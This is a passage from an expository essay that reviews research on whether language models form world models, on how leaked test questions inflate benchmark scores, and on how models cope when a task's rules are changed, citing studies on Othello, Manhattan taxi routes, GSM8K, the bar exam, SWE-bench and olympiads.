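The local rules don't settle whether Othello-GPT has a world model in the strong sense, because a large set of them could still produce a correct and consistent board.

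### Places, colours, chess and programs

Most of the evidence from models trained on ordinary text concerns the weak sense. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used linear probes on Meta's Llama 2 models to estimate where named places are and when historical figures lived. We would expect this if the models had learned geography and history, but simpler statistics can carry similar information. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2012 paper by Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh, who found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth, presumably because places near each other tend to appear together in the story. So reading a city's coordinates from a model doesn't show whether the model can use them to plan a journey.

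Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, found that the arrangement of colour words inside models such as BERT partly matches a standard three-dimensional map of colours. They didn't expect a complete match, because people's use of colour words depends on much more than what colours look like.

*Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) reports that directions inside language models distinguish unlikely events from impossible ones and reflect people's ratings of how probable a scenario is. This is harder to explain by word frequency alone, since unlikely and impossible events are both rare in text.

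In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a network on records of real chess games. Probes of its internal activations could recover both the board position and an estimate of the players' skill, which helps predict moves because weaker players make different ones. Editing the network's internal board changed its moves accordingly, which is evidence that the network uses this board to choose moves.

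In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a network on short programs that move a robot around a grid. Each program came with examples of the grid before and after it ran, but never with the steps in between. A probe could still read the intermediate grids from the network's activity. To check that the probe wasn't running the programs itself, they changed what the instructions meant and trained a new probe on the same activity. The new probe did worse.

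Jin and Rinard trained their network on programs paired with examples of inputs and outputs. The model in Bender and Koller's Java example has no such examples, so Jin and Rinard's result doesn't contradict Bender and Koller's argument, but it does show how much a network can learn from them.

### Good directions from a bad map

In the corridor, the robot can step left or right from both square 2 and square 3, so a network that confused the two squares would still predict legal next steps. The squares differ only in the longer sequences they allow, because the robot can go left twice from square 3 but not from square 2. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) based two tests of the strong sense on this observation in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*.

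- **Compression** tests whether the network treats the same situation alike. "Right, right" and "right, right, left, right" both lead to square 3, so whatever can follow one can follow the other. (The name has no connection with the compression account of understanding.)
- **Distinction** tests whether the network tells different situations apart. After "right, right", it should allow two steps left, and after a single "right" it should not.

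They applied these tests to networks trained on directions through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southwest". One network trained on 2.9 million shortest routes, another on 31 million routes that allowed for varying traffic, and a third on 91 million random walks. On new trips, 96% to 99% of the networks' routes were valid, and the first network found the shortest route 97% of the time.

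For the compression test, the team took pairs of routes that reached the same intersection and had the same destination. They generated 30 continuations of one route and checked whether the network gave every turn in them a probability of more than 1% after the other route. The pair failed if any turn did not meet that threshold. For the distinction test, they considered continuations that are possible from one place but not from another. Recall is the share of these that the network also allows only from the first place.

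The table also includes the two Othello networks, which Vafa and colleagues tested the same way. The Othello figures in the probe column come from Li and colleagues. In a detour, the researchers replaced the network's chosen move with a random legal one.

| Network | Position or board read by a probe | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes or games with detours at 10% of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
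| Taxi, shortest routes | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Taxi, routes with traffic | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Taxi, random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 90% | 0.00 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Othello, random games | 98% | 0.98 | 1.00 | 97% |

All five networks have a world model in the weak sense, but only the Othello network trained on random games comes close to having one in the strong sense. That network may use many local rules, but together they produce a consistent board.

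Random training data seems to help because shortest routes and expert games cover only a narrow range of situations. With random moves, the network must handle any legal move. The random data sets were also much larger, so part of the difference may be due to the amount of training.

Vafa and colleagues then tried to draw the map that the taxi routes implied. Even for the network trained on random walks, the map included streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and streets that could only exist as flyovers. When the team added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors weren't just random.

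Researchers gave language models a puzzle about three people in three seats. "Ann is in seat 1 and Ben is in seat 2" and "Ben is in seat 2 and Carl is in seat 3" describe the same arrangement, so any further statement should fit both or neither. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but it gave conflicting answers about equivalent descriptions in 79% of the situations tested. GPT-4 came out in 2023, and we can't assume its result holds for later models trained on answers checked for correctness.

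### Losing one's place on the map

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the taxi network trained on random walks and reached a different conclusion. They averaged this activity at each intersection and used the averages to identify the taxi's position, with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections.

The researchers then replaced the signal for the taxi's position with the signal for another intersection, one turn from the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the network chose the turn that led to the destination from the new position, which it never did without the edit. The network also seems to represent the streets. When they switched on the signal for an intersection and supplied a turn, the correct next intersection had the strongest response for 77% of streets. Another signal gives the direction of the destination.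 Without it, the network still made legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant places.

So the network has a good map but sometimes loses track of where the taxi is on it. Signals for thousands of intersections overlap because they share a small part of the network's activity. When the taxi has made 60 turns and is still far from its destination, which almost never happened in training, the signal for its true position weakens and the signal for another intersection can become stronger. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar signals, so most of these mistakes do no harm. But if the wrong intersection allows different turns, the network may send the taxi down a street that doesn't exist.

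To test this explanation, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every turn. The share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. These gains support their account, but 0.69 is still far from perfect, and the researchers had to supply the position that the network was losing.

Their defence doesn't extend to the networks trained on the other routes. In the network trained on shortest routes, they could reliably identify only 13% of intersections, and in the one trained on routes with traffic only 17%, so both networks do seem to lack a precise map. Vafa and colleagues' probe had scored over 90% on both, probably in part because it averaged over trips, which gives busy intersections more weight.

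Beckmann and colleagues recommend asking which parts of the job a network can do, such as storing the map, tracking a position on it and choosing a direction. For the network trained on random walks, this is more informative than a single verdict on whether it has a world model in the strong sense, because its map is coherent but it sometimes tracks its position incorrectly.

### Orbits without gravity

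A network that has learned how a world works should learn new tasks in that world more easily. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a test that doesn't require looking inside the network. A learner given a few examples has to guess the remaining cases, and its guesses show which cases it treats as alike.

In the corridor, the test assigns each square a random label, 0 or 1. The researchers fine-tune the network on a few series of steps, each with the label of the square it ends on, and then ask it to label other series. They repeat this with many random labellings. If the network relies on the squares, it will give the same label to series that end on the same square, and will often give different labels to series that end on different squares. The test scores each property, where 1 is perfect and 0 means that the network is uninformative.

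On the five-square corridor, a transformer's top prediction for the next step was always legal, but the model scored 0.48 for treating the same square consistently and 0.68 for telling squares apart. On Othello, a transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the same two measures. An untrained copy scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training did not improve either score.

The most striking result concerns planets. The team trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, described only by the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals. It predicted positions in unseen systems almost perfectly. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which follows Newton's law:

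F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The network's predictions were poor. When the team used software to search for a formula that fitted them, the software found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. In one sample, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. The same software found Newton's law every time from the predictions of a simple learner that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

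The comparison is somewhat unfair to the network because the simple learner was given the planets' masses. A small planet's mass has almost no effect on its path, so it is hard to infer from a list of positions. Even someone who knew Newton's law could work out only a planet's acceleration from its path, not the force on it. But this doesn't explain why a formula would leave out distance, since the distances were in the data.

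Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relied on rules of thumb specific to each task. They found a similar pattern in Othello, where a network fine-tuned to output the whole board often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. It had recovered as much of the board as it needed to predict the next move, which is all its training had rewarded. The taxi network also groups places by their legal turns, which Beckmann and colleagues regard as useful protection against mistakes.

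These results don't contradict the linear probe's 99.6% accuracy on Othello-GPT. The network can contain information about the board that affects which moves it predicts, even if that information isn't in a form that helps the network learn something new about the board.

### What can a model do with a partial world model?

A partial world model can support good predictions in familiar situations, as it does in the taxi network trained on shortest routes. That network understands how to get around Manhattan if the standard is giving right answers, but not by Mitchell and Krakauer's standard. They expect a system with causal concepts to cope with new circumstances, and a random detour at one turn in ten ruined 92% of the network's routes. The Othello network trained on random games meets their standard within the small world of the game. It gives the right moves even on impossible boards,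 which is strong evidence against the claim that surface statistics explain everything such a network does.

Drawing conclusions about large language models is harder. The record of an Othello game determines the board completely, whereas a story leaves out most of what is true in its world. The tests also require researchers to know all of a world's states and rules, so they can't be used for most of what people ask chatbots about. Ordinary text resembles championship games more than random ones in one respect, because people write about what makes sense to do and rarely mention the obvious. We might therefore expect models to have gaps where people don't bother to write things down, and the errors about the transparent bag of popcorn may be an example.

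People wouldn't get perfect scores on these tests either. Both Vafa studies compare networks with a perfect map or a learner that has the true state, a higher standard than human performance. People's mental maps are often inconsistent. Many Americans, for example, think Reno is east of San Diego because Nevada is east of California, but Reno is further west. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately without knowing the law of gravity, so he would have failed the force test too.

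The taxi test is also harder than driving. A driver who loses track of her position can look at a street sign, but the network receives only its destination and a list of turns, like a blindfolded passenger. Most people who know Manhattan well would lose their place after 60 turns with a blindfold on, and we wouldn't conclude that they had no mental map of the city. The network trained on shortest routes is more like a driver who memorized only the fastest routes and is lost after one wrong turn.

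The seating puzzle is the task where people would probably do much better than the model did. Three people can sit in three seats in only six ways, so anyone can list them on paper and check whether two descriptions allow the same arrangements.

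## Have headline results been inflated by test questions seen in training?

The tests in the previous section need a small world whose states and rules researchers know completely. For most of what language models do, the evidence is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an agreed way of marking the answers. If the training data contain the questions, the answers or close paraphrases of them, the score reflects memory as well as ability. Researchers call this overlap contamination.

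Test questions can end up in training data without anyone cheating. Benchmark makers publish their questions so that others can use them, and developers collect web text in bulk. Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests, posts every competitor's solutions once a contest ends. Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, which can contain test questions. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, found reworded versions of 12.8% of HumanEval, an OpenAI programming test, in a training set that GPT-3.5 had generated.

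Precautions can fail too. The makers of a large benchmark called BIG-bench put a "canary", a distinctive string of characters, in every file so that developers who searched for it could leave those files out of their training data. Parts of BIG-bench still got into GPT-4's training data, according to *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023).

### How much can leaked questions add?

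Suppose a share c of the questions has leaked and the model answers all of those correctly. On the rest, it gets a share p right, which is its true accuracy. Then

reported score = c + (1 − c) · p

If 20% of a test's questions appeared in a model's training data and the model answers all of those correctly, a model with a true accuracy of 50% scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%.

If a model correctly answers every test question that leaked into its training data, its score rises by c · (1 − p), where c is the share of questions leaked and p is its true accuracy. Leaks therefore help weak models most. If 20% of a test leaks, a model with a true accuracy of 10% scores 28%, while one with a true accuracy of 95% scores 96%. A strong model's score can barely rise even when much of the test was in its training data.

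Seeing test questions in training may inflate scores less than expected, because a model doesn't remember everything it has read. Carlini and colleagues found that models are much more likely to memorize passages that appear many times in the training data. If a model has memorized the answers to a share c of the questions, its accuracy on the rest is p = (score − c) / (1 − c), but outsiders rarely know c.

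### Detecting leaked questions

Anyone who has the training text can search it for the test questions. GPT-3's developers counted any run of 13 shared words as contamination, and GPT-4's counted 50 shared characters. Yang and colleagues showed that a paraphrase easily gets past such rules. One question in GSM8K, OpenAI's 2021 set of grade-school maths problems, is about a woman called Janet whose ducks lay 16 eggs per day. In the paraphrase, the ducks "produce 16 eggs each day", Janet "consumes" three of them instead of eating them, and the rest is reworded in the same way. The numbers and the answer are the same, but the two versions never share more than four words in a row.

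The team then trained Meta's Llama 2 13B on paraphrases of the GSM8K test questions, and its score on the original questions rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. Training the same model on a Chinese translation of MMLU, an English multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, raised its score on the original from 54.8% to 80.9%. The team leaked the whole test on purpose in these experiments, so the results show how much paraphrased or translated questions can raise scores, but not how often such questions end up in training data.

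Searching for overlapping text also raises false alarms. Yang and colleagues give the example of two different group theory questions that share the answer options "True, True", "False, False" and so on. Their method finds the training passages closest in meaning to a test question, then asks a strong model such as GPT-4 whether any of them is really the same question. Using this method, they found 8% to 18% of HumanEval in two widely used collections of training text.

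Most developers keep their training text private, so outsiders need an indirect way to check it for test questions. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) describes a test based on question order. The questions in a benchmark file are listed in an arbitrary order, so a model should favor the published order only if it has memorized the file. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its published order, then shuffles the questions and calculates it again. Without contamination, there is a one in a thousand chance that the published order would get a higher probability than all of 999 random shuffles.

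The paper reports that the test works on models as small as 1.4 billion parameters and on files that appeared only a few times in training. The test found little evidence of widespread contamination in four popular public models. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to multilingual benchmarks and reports contamination in 7-billion-parameter chat models from Google, Meta and Mistral, but none in the base version of Google's Gemma. The chat version of Gemma may therefore have been trained on the questions during post-training.

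A positive result on the order test is strong evidence that the file was in the training data, but it doesn't show how many points the leak added. A negative result is weaker evidence that there was no leak, since questions could also leak one at a time, or as paraphrases in a different order.

### Contest problems before and after the cutoff

The third method compares a model's performance on questions published before and after the date its training text ends. GPT-4's training text ends in September 2021, apart from a small amount of later material. *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* (2023) reports a steep drop in GPT-4's performance on Codeforces problems published after that date.

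Leaked answers would explain the drop on newer problems, and leaks are likely when a site publishes its solutions. But these problems may also be harder, or use ideas that were uncommon in 2021, and a model that had seen no leaked answers would do worse on them too.

Roberts and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They collected Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and puzzles from Project Euler, a site of mathematical problems that people usually solve by writing code. They counted how often each problem came up on GitHub, where programmers share code, and allowed for its official difficulty rating. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did better on problems that came up more often, but only if the problems dated from before the cutoff. If popular problems were simply easier, popularity should have predicted success after the cutoff as well. Newer problems have had less time to collect mentions,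 which weakens the comparison, but leakage is still the best explanation for at least a good part of the drop.

GPT-4 did much worse on new contest problems than its results on old ones suggested. This was a fair criticism of a 2023 model, but applying it to later models would require repeating the test.

### A new copy of GSM8K

When test questions have no dates, researchers can write new ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, paid people to write 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K without using language models. They kept the set, GSM1k, private.

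The team at Scale AI, a data company, checked whether the GSM1k problems were harder than those in GSM8K, since that could also explain lower scores. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k identified the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. Two older models trained on text from before GSM8K came out, one of them GPT-2, scored about the same on both sets.

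Some newer models did worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, by up to 8%. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's showed a gap at almost every size. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or none. Even the models with large gaps could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on GSM1k but still got more than half of it right.

Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that the company cleaned the data for its largest model alone, and suggest that a strong enough model can solve the problems whether or not it has seen them. The formula supports this. If 10% of the questions leaked into the training data of every model in a family, a model with a true accuracy of 50% would gain 5 points and one with a true accuracy of 95% would gain half a point. So the lack of a gap doesn't show that the leading models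 had clean data.

Leaked questions also don't explain all of the gaps. Models that assigned higher probability to the GSM8K questions tended to have larger gaps, but with clear exceptions. The training text of the Llemma models contained a few GSM8K questions, yet they had almost no gap. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps, although it didn't assign the questions especially high probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its developers leaked the correct chains of reasoning through the system that graded its steps. Developers can also overfit a benchmark without leaking anything, by collecting training problems that resemble it or by releasing whichever version of a model scores best on it.

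### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had scored in about the top 10% on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. This is probably the best-known headline result to be revised downward, for a reason unrelated to leaked questions.

GPT-4's reported score was 298 out of 400. The exam's authors don't publish percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for its figure. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that it matches a chart from a February sitting in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. Martínez compared the same score with other groups:

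| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile for the whole exam among those who passed. First-time candidates average 287.6, so a score of 298 is only slightly above their average. The percentiles for first-time candidates and for those who passed are estimates, since Martínez had to assume that scores follow a bell curve.

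He also checked the score itself. In his test, GPT-4 got 75.6% of the multiple-choice questions right, against 75.7% originally. The essay scores are more doubtful, because the lawyers who graded the essays had no official marking guide or training as bar examiners, and at first they knew which essays GPT-4 had written.

The claim that GPT-4 passed the Uniform Bar Exam is much better supported than the claim that it scored in the top 10%. The most common passing score among states that use the exam is 270. GPT-4 earned 158 points on the multiple-choice half, so it needed only 112 of the 200 points for essays. Graders gave its essays 140, so it would have fallen short only if they had overrated them by more than 28 points.

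### Two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model must change the project's code so that it passes hidden tests. AI developers reported scores on it for most new models until February 2026, when OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*.

The company had used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task descriptions word for word. Given only the ID of one task, Gemini wrote out the description and the fix, including the line numbers. The models can't have worked out these details, so they must have seen at least some of the answers in training.

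OpenAI also had engineers review 138 tasks that its model o3 often failed. It judged 59.4% of them faulty, about 82 tasks or 16% of the benchmark, mostly because the hidden tests required details that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name. If nobody could solve these without inside knowledge, even a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best reported score was 80.9%.

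Leaked answers raise scores, while unfair tests lower them. The two faults also interact, because a model that remembers the original fix knows the function name an unfair test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added about 6 points to its score. In its written reasoning on one of them, it recalled that Django, a web framework, had added a parameter called "edit_only" around version 4.1, and the tests required exactly that parameter. A programmer who keeps up with Django might have known this too, so some of the 6 points may not come from leaked answers. Even so, nobody can turn a score near 80% into an estimate of ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

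OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The same questioning had produced fewer signs of leakage there, and no model reproduced a complete fix. But OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, this time because of broken tasks rather than leakage. An automated review that ended with a human judgment found 27.4% of the 731 public tasks broken, and a separate group of engineers put the figure at 34.1%.

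The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27% to 34% of the tasks are broken, at least 8 to 14 of those 80 points must come from broken tasks. Weak tests that accepted incomplete fixes would explain some of these points, while overly strict tests pushed scores down. Broken tasks make up only about a third of the benchmark, too few to account for the whole 57-point rise, so models did improve, but the final figure is unreliable.

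### New olympiad problems

A model can't have memorized a question first published after its training ended. Mathematics olympiads publish new questions every year, and the harder ones require full proofs, so a model can't do well by guessing the final answer.

The first results supported the sceptics. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) evaluated 11 of the best reasoning models on the 2025 US olympiad shortly after students sat it in March, and reports "substantial limitations" in their ability to write rigorous proofs. The same kind of model was already doing well on contests that check only the final answer, so it was reasonable to suspect that these models had learned to produce answers without learning to write proofs.

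That July, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a gold medal. Of the 630 human contestants, 67 reached that level and five got full marks, according to Profit's *Google and OpenAI AI models reach gold level scores at math olympiad*. Dawn (2025) quotes the IMO's president confirming Google's score. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad* points out that the IMO couldn't verify OpenAI's result because OpenAI hadn't entered.

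Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the change was less sudden than it looked. In March, its writer thought the available models already had much of what they needed to solve many of the US problems, and Google's Deep Think system later solved one of the harder ones. Deep Think's US results are weaker evidence than its IMO results because the US problems were already public.

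*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the MathArena project at ETH Zurich, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 US math olympiad. A panel of language models graded the proofs, and then people reviewed all of them. The exam took place in March and the paper appeared in May, so the problems had little time to get into the model's training data. GPT-5.5 also scored 74% on research-level questions taken from new papers. The models couldn't search the web for those papers.

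The IMO set its 2026 problems on 15 and 16 July (Australian Maths Trust, *Australia's brightest young mathematicians compete on the world stage in Shanghai*, 2026). Several claims that AI systems had scored full marks followed within weeks. The first three in the table below are from The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, and the last is from Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*.

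| System | Claimed score | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 of 42 | IMO organisers, according to the company |
| Huawei's Celia | 42 of 42 | Known from the company's statement |
| Four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI | 42 of 42 each | Deedy Das, an investor, who posted the scores on LinkedIn |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 of 42 (gold began at 29) | Graders hired or chosen by Cline, who didn't know which model wrote each proof |

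None of these claims is as well established as Google's 2025 score, which the IMO's president confirmed by name. The DeepSeek result also depends on a single point, and Cline ran the models in a programming tool that it makes. Still, only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks, and it would be odd if all of these separate claims were badly wrong.

### Scores that leakage can't explain

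On an exam written after training ends, c is zero, and the formula reduces to the true accuracy. Leakage alone could explain Google's 2025 gold medal only if five of the six problems had reached the model before the contest. The same reasoning applies to the new GSM1k problems. Leakage did inflate GPT-4's record on old programming problems and some smaller models' scores on GSM8K, and it makes SWE-bench Verified useless for comparing the best models. But it doesn't explain the leading models' results on grade-school arithmetic or the olympiad.

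A question that wasn't in the training data can still resemble one that was. Olympiad problems draw on standard techniques, so a model might solve a new one by adapting a proof it has read. Testing only on unseen questions can't rule this out, so some researchers alter the questions, as in GSM-Symbolic, a version of GSM8K with changed names and numbers.

*Beyond Benchmarks* also tests models on false statements based on recent research papers. Models often write supposed proofs of them. A student who could solve nearly every problem on the US olympiad would probably notice more often when a proof wasn't working.

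## Do skills survive when the rules of a task are changed?

In base 10, 27 + 62 is 89. Column addition works the same way in base 9, except that a column carries at nine instead of ten. Adding 7 and 2 gives nine, so we write 0 and carry 1. Adding 2, 6 and the carried 1 gives nine again, so we write 0 and carry 1, and the answer is 100.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) defines a counterfactual task as a version of a task that changes its usual conditions, such as the number base, and keeps the rest the same. Unlike Mystery Blocksworld, which changes only the names in a problem, a counterfactual task changes a rule. A model with a general method should do about equally well under both sets of conditions, and a model that depends on the usual conditions should do worse under the changed ones.

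A lower score counts against the model only if the changed task isn't simply harder than the original. Compared with base 10, sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. Researchers can measure the added difficulty by giving the same problems to people. The model may also have missed or ignored the new rule, so researchers need a simple check that it is following the rule.

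### Base 9 and other unusual conditions

As a check for the arithmetic task, Wu and colleagues asked for the next whole number. In base 9, for example, the number after 28 is 30. The table shows how GPT-4 did when prompted to work step by step.

| Base | Next number | Two-digit sums | Two-digit sums after 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 90.0% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
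| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 91.0% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 100.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 could usually count in base 9, so it had grasped the rule, but it got most of the base-9 sums wrong. GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's PaLM-2 got fewer than 10% right, but their results are harder to interpret because they were also worse at counting in base 9.

Familiarity seems to explain the pattern better than difficulty does. Base 16 has 256 sums of two single digits to know and base 9 has only 81, yet GPT-4 did much better in base 16, which programmers use all the time, than in base 9, which hardly anyone uses. A cleaner comparison comes from a task in which models gave the coordinates of objects from compass directions. Swapping north with south is as hard as swapping east with west, and GPT-4 passed the check for both. It placed every object correctly 71% of the time with north and south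 swapped, but only 23% of the time with east and west swapped. Wu and colleagues point out that some plotting software has its vertical axis upside down, so the north-south swap was probably familiar.

GPT-4 also did worse on the other changed tasks. When the researchers told it that a version of the programming language Python numbered lists from 1 instead of 0, its accuracy at predicting a program's output fell from 73.5% to 24.8%. On logic problems, its accuracy fell from 98.8% to 82.7% when the premises contradicted common sense.

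The last column of the table is evidence that skills can survive a change of rules. There are more than 5,000 sums of two two-digit numbers in base 9, so GPT-4 can't have copied its answers from 16 examples. Once it had seen the procedure worked out, it could mostly follow it. Wu and colleagues stress the gap that remained, but they also found that models that did better on the usual version of a task tended to do better on the changed one. They conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model.

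The study didn't test people, so its suggestion that they can adapt to new conditions given enough time is a hypothesis, though a plausible one for base 9. All four models date from 2023 or earlier, so GPT-4's 38.6% is not evidence about current models.

### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

If "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", what should "i j k l" become? Most people say "i j k m", because the last letter moved one place along the alphabet. Douglas Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell devised puzzles like this to study analogy. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Webb, Holyoak and Lu gave a new set of them to GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. GPT-3 did better than the students overall.

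Critics suspected that GPT-3 was relying on the ordinary alphabet, which is very common in training text. *Response* (2023) changed the alphabet and used larger steps between letters, and concluded that the evidence might not support the original claim. It used human results to confirm that the new problems were solvable.

Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding* gives an example of a puzzle with a changed alphabet. The letters b and u swap places, so the alphabet begins a, u, c, d and ends s, t, b, v, w, x, y, z. If "a u c d" becomes "a u c e", then "q r s t" should become "q r s b", but a solver who uses the ordinary alphabet will answer "q r s u". Martha Lewis and Mitchell found that people did well with both ordinary and altered alphabets, while every GPT model they tested did worse with the altered ones.

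Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the models may have failed at counting. A model can recall which letter comes next in a familiar alphabet, but in a shuffled one it has to find a letter's position and count from there. GPT-4 solved the altered problems about as well as people did when it could write and run code, but without code it did as badly as the critics had reported.

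This is good evidence that GPT-4 had spotted the relation between the strings, because a program can only apply a rule that GPT-4 has written into it. But counting is a better explanation for steps of two letters than for steps of one, because finding the letter after t in a printed alphabet only requires finding t and reading the next letter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), by Lewis and Mitchell, therefore included comprehension checks modelled on Wu and colleagues', as well as alphabets made of symbols.

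The two sides also disagree about what the failures mean. Webb and his colleagues want to know whether a model can recognize an analogy, so they treat trouble with counting as a distraction. Mitchell told an audience that "being reliable and doing the right thing in a new situation" is the core of understanding. By that standard, a model that recognizes the analogy but gives the wrong letter still falls short, whatever the reason. The dispute covers only models up to GPT-4, so it doesn't show whether later ones still fail.

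### Maths problems with new numbers

A milder test keeps the rules but changes the details. In *GSM-Symbolic*, a study from Apple, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and gave the resulting 5,000 questions to 25 models. Changing the names affected the models' scores less than changing the numbers did.

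They also added clauses that look relevant but shouldn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
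|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% | 10.1% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models copy reasoning steps they saw in training and can't do genuine logical reasoning. The evidence from changing the numbers in questions is too weak to support that conclusion. With only 100 original questions, a score of 92% may be partly luck. A model whose true accuracy was 88.3% would get at least 92 of 100 questions right about one time in six.

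Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, object to the original statistical test, which treated the score on the 100 questions as exact. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept in an appendix that the drops are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, which they don't share.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the changed-number questions on 20 of the original models, all open-weight. They estimated, for each model,

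log-odds of a correct answer = d + b · v + c · γ

Here d is the difficulty of the template, v is 1 for a new version and 0 for an original question, and γ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in the question, so each extra digit adds 1. The coefficient b measures any drop that remains after accounting for difficulty and large numbers.

Without γ, only 8 of the 20 models had a statistically significant drop. The new questions also tended to contain larger numbers than the old ones, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had tried to keep the sizes similar. Accounting for the larger numbers removed the significance in half of the remaining cases. For five of the eight models, the drop was also no longer significant under any of four other prompt formats, including two that asked for a short program to do the arithmetic.

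A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, since 100 questions are too few to detect a small one. Trouble with larger numbers also counts somewhat against a model, because it's a sign of weak arithmetic even when the model has followed the story correctly. We'd expect it from a model that adds with a collection of partial rules.

### Clauses that may not be irrelevant

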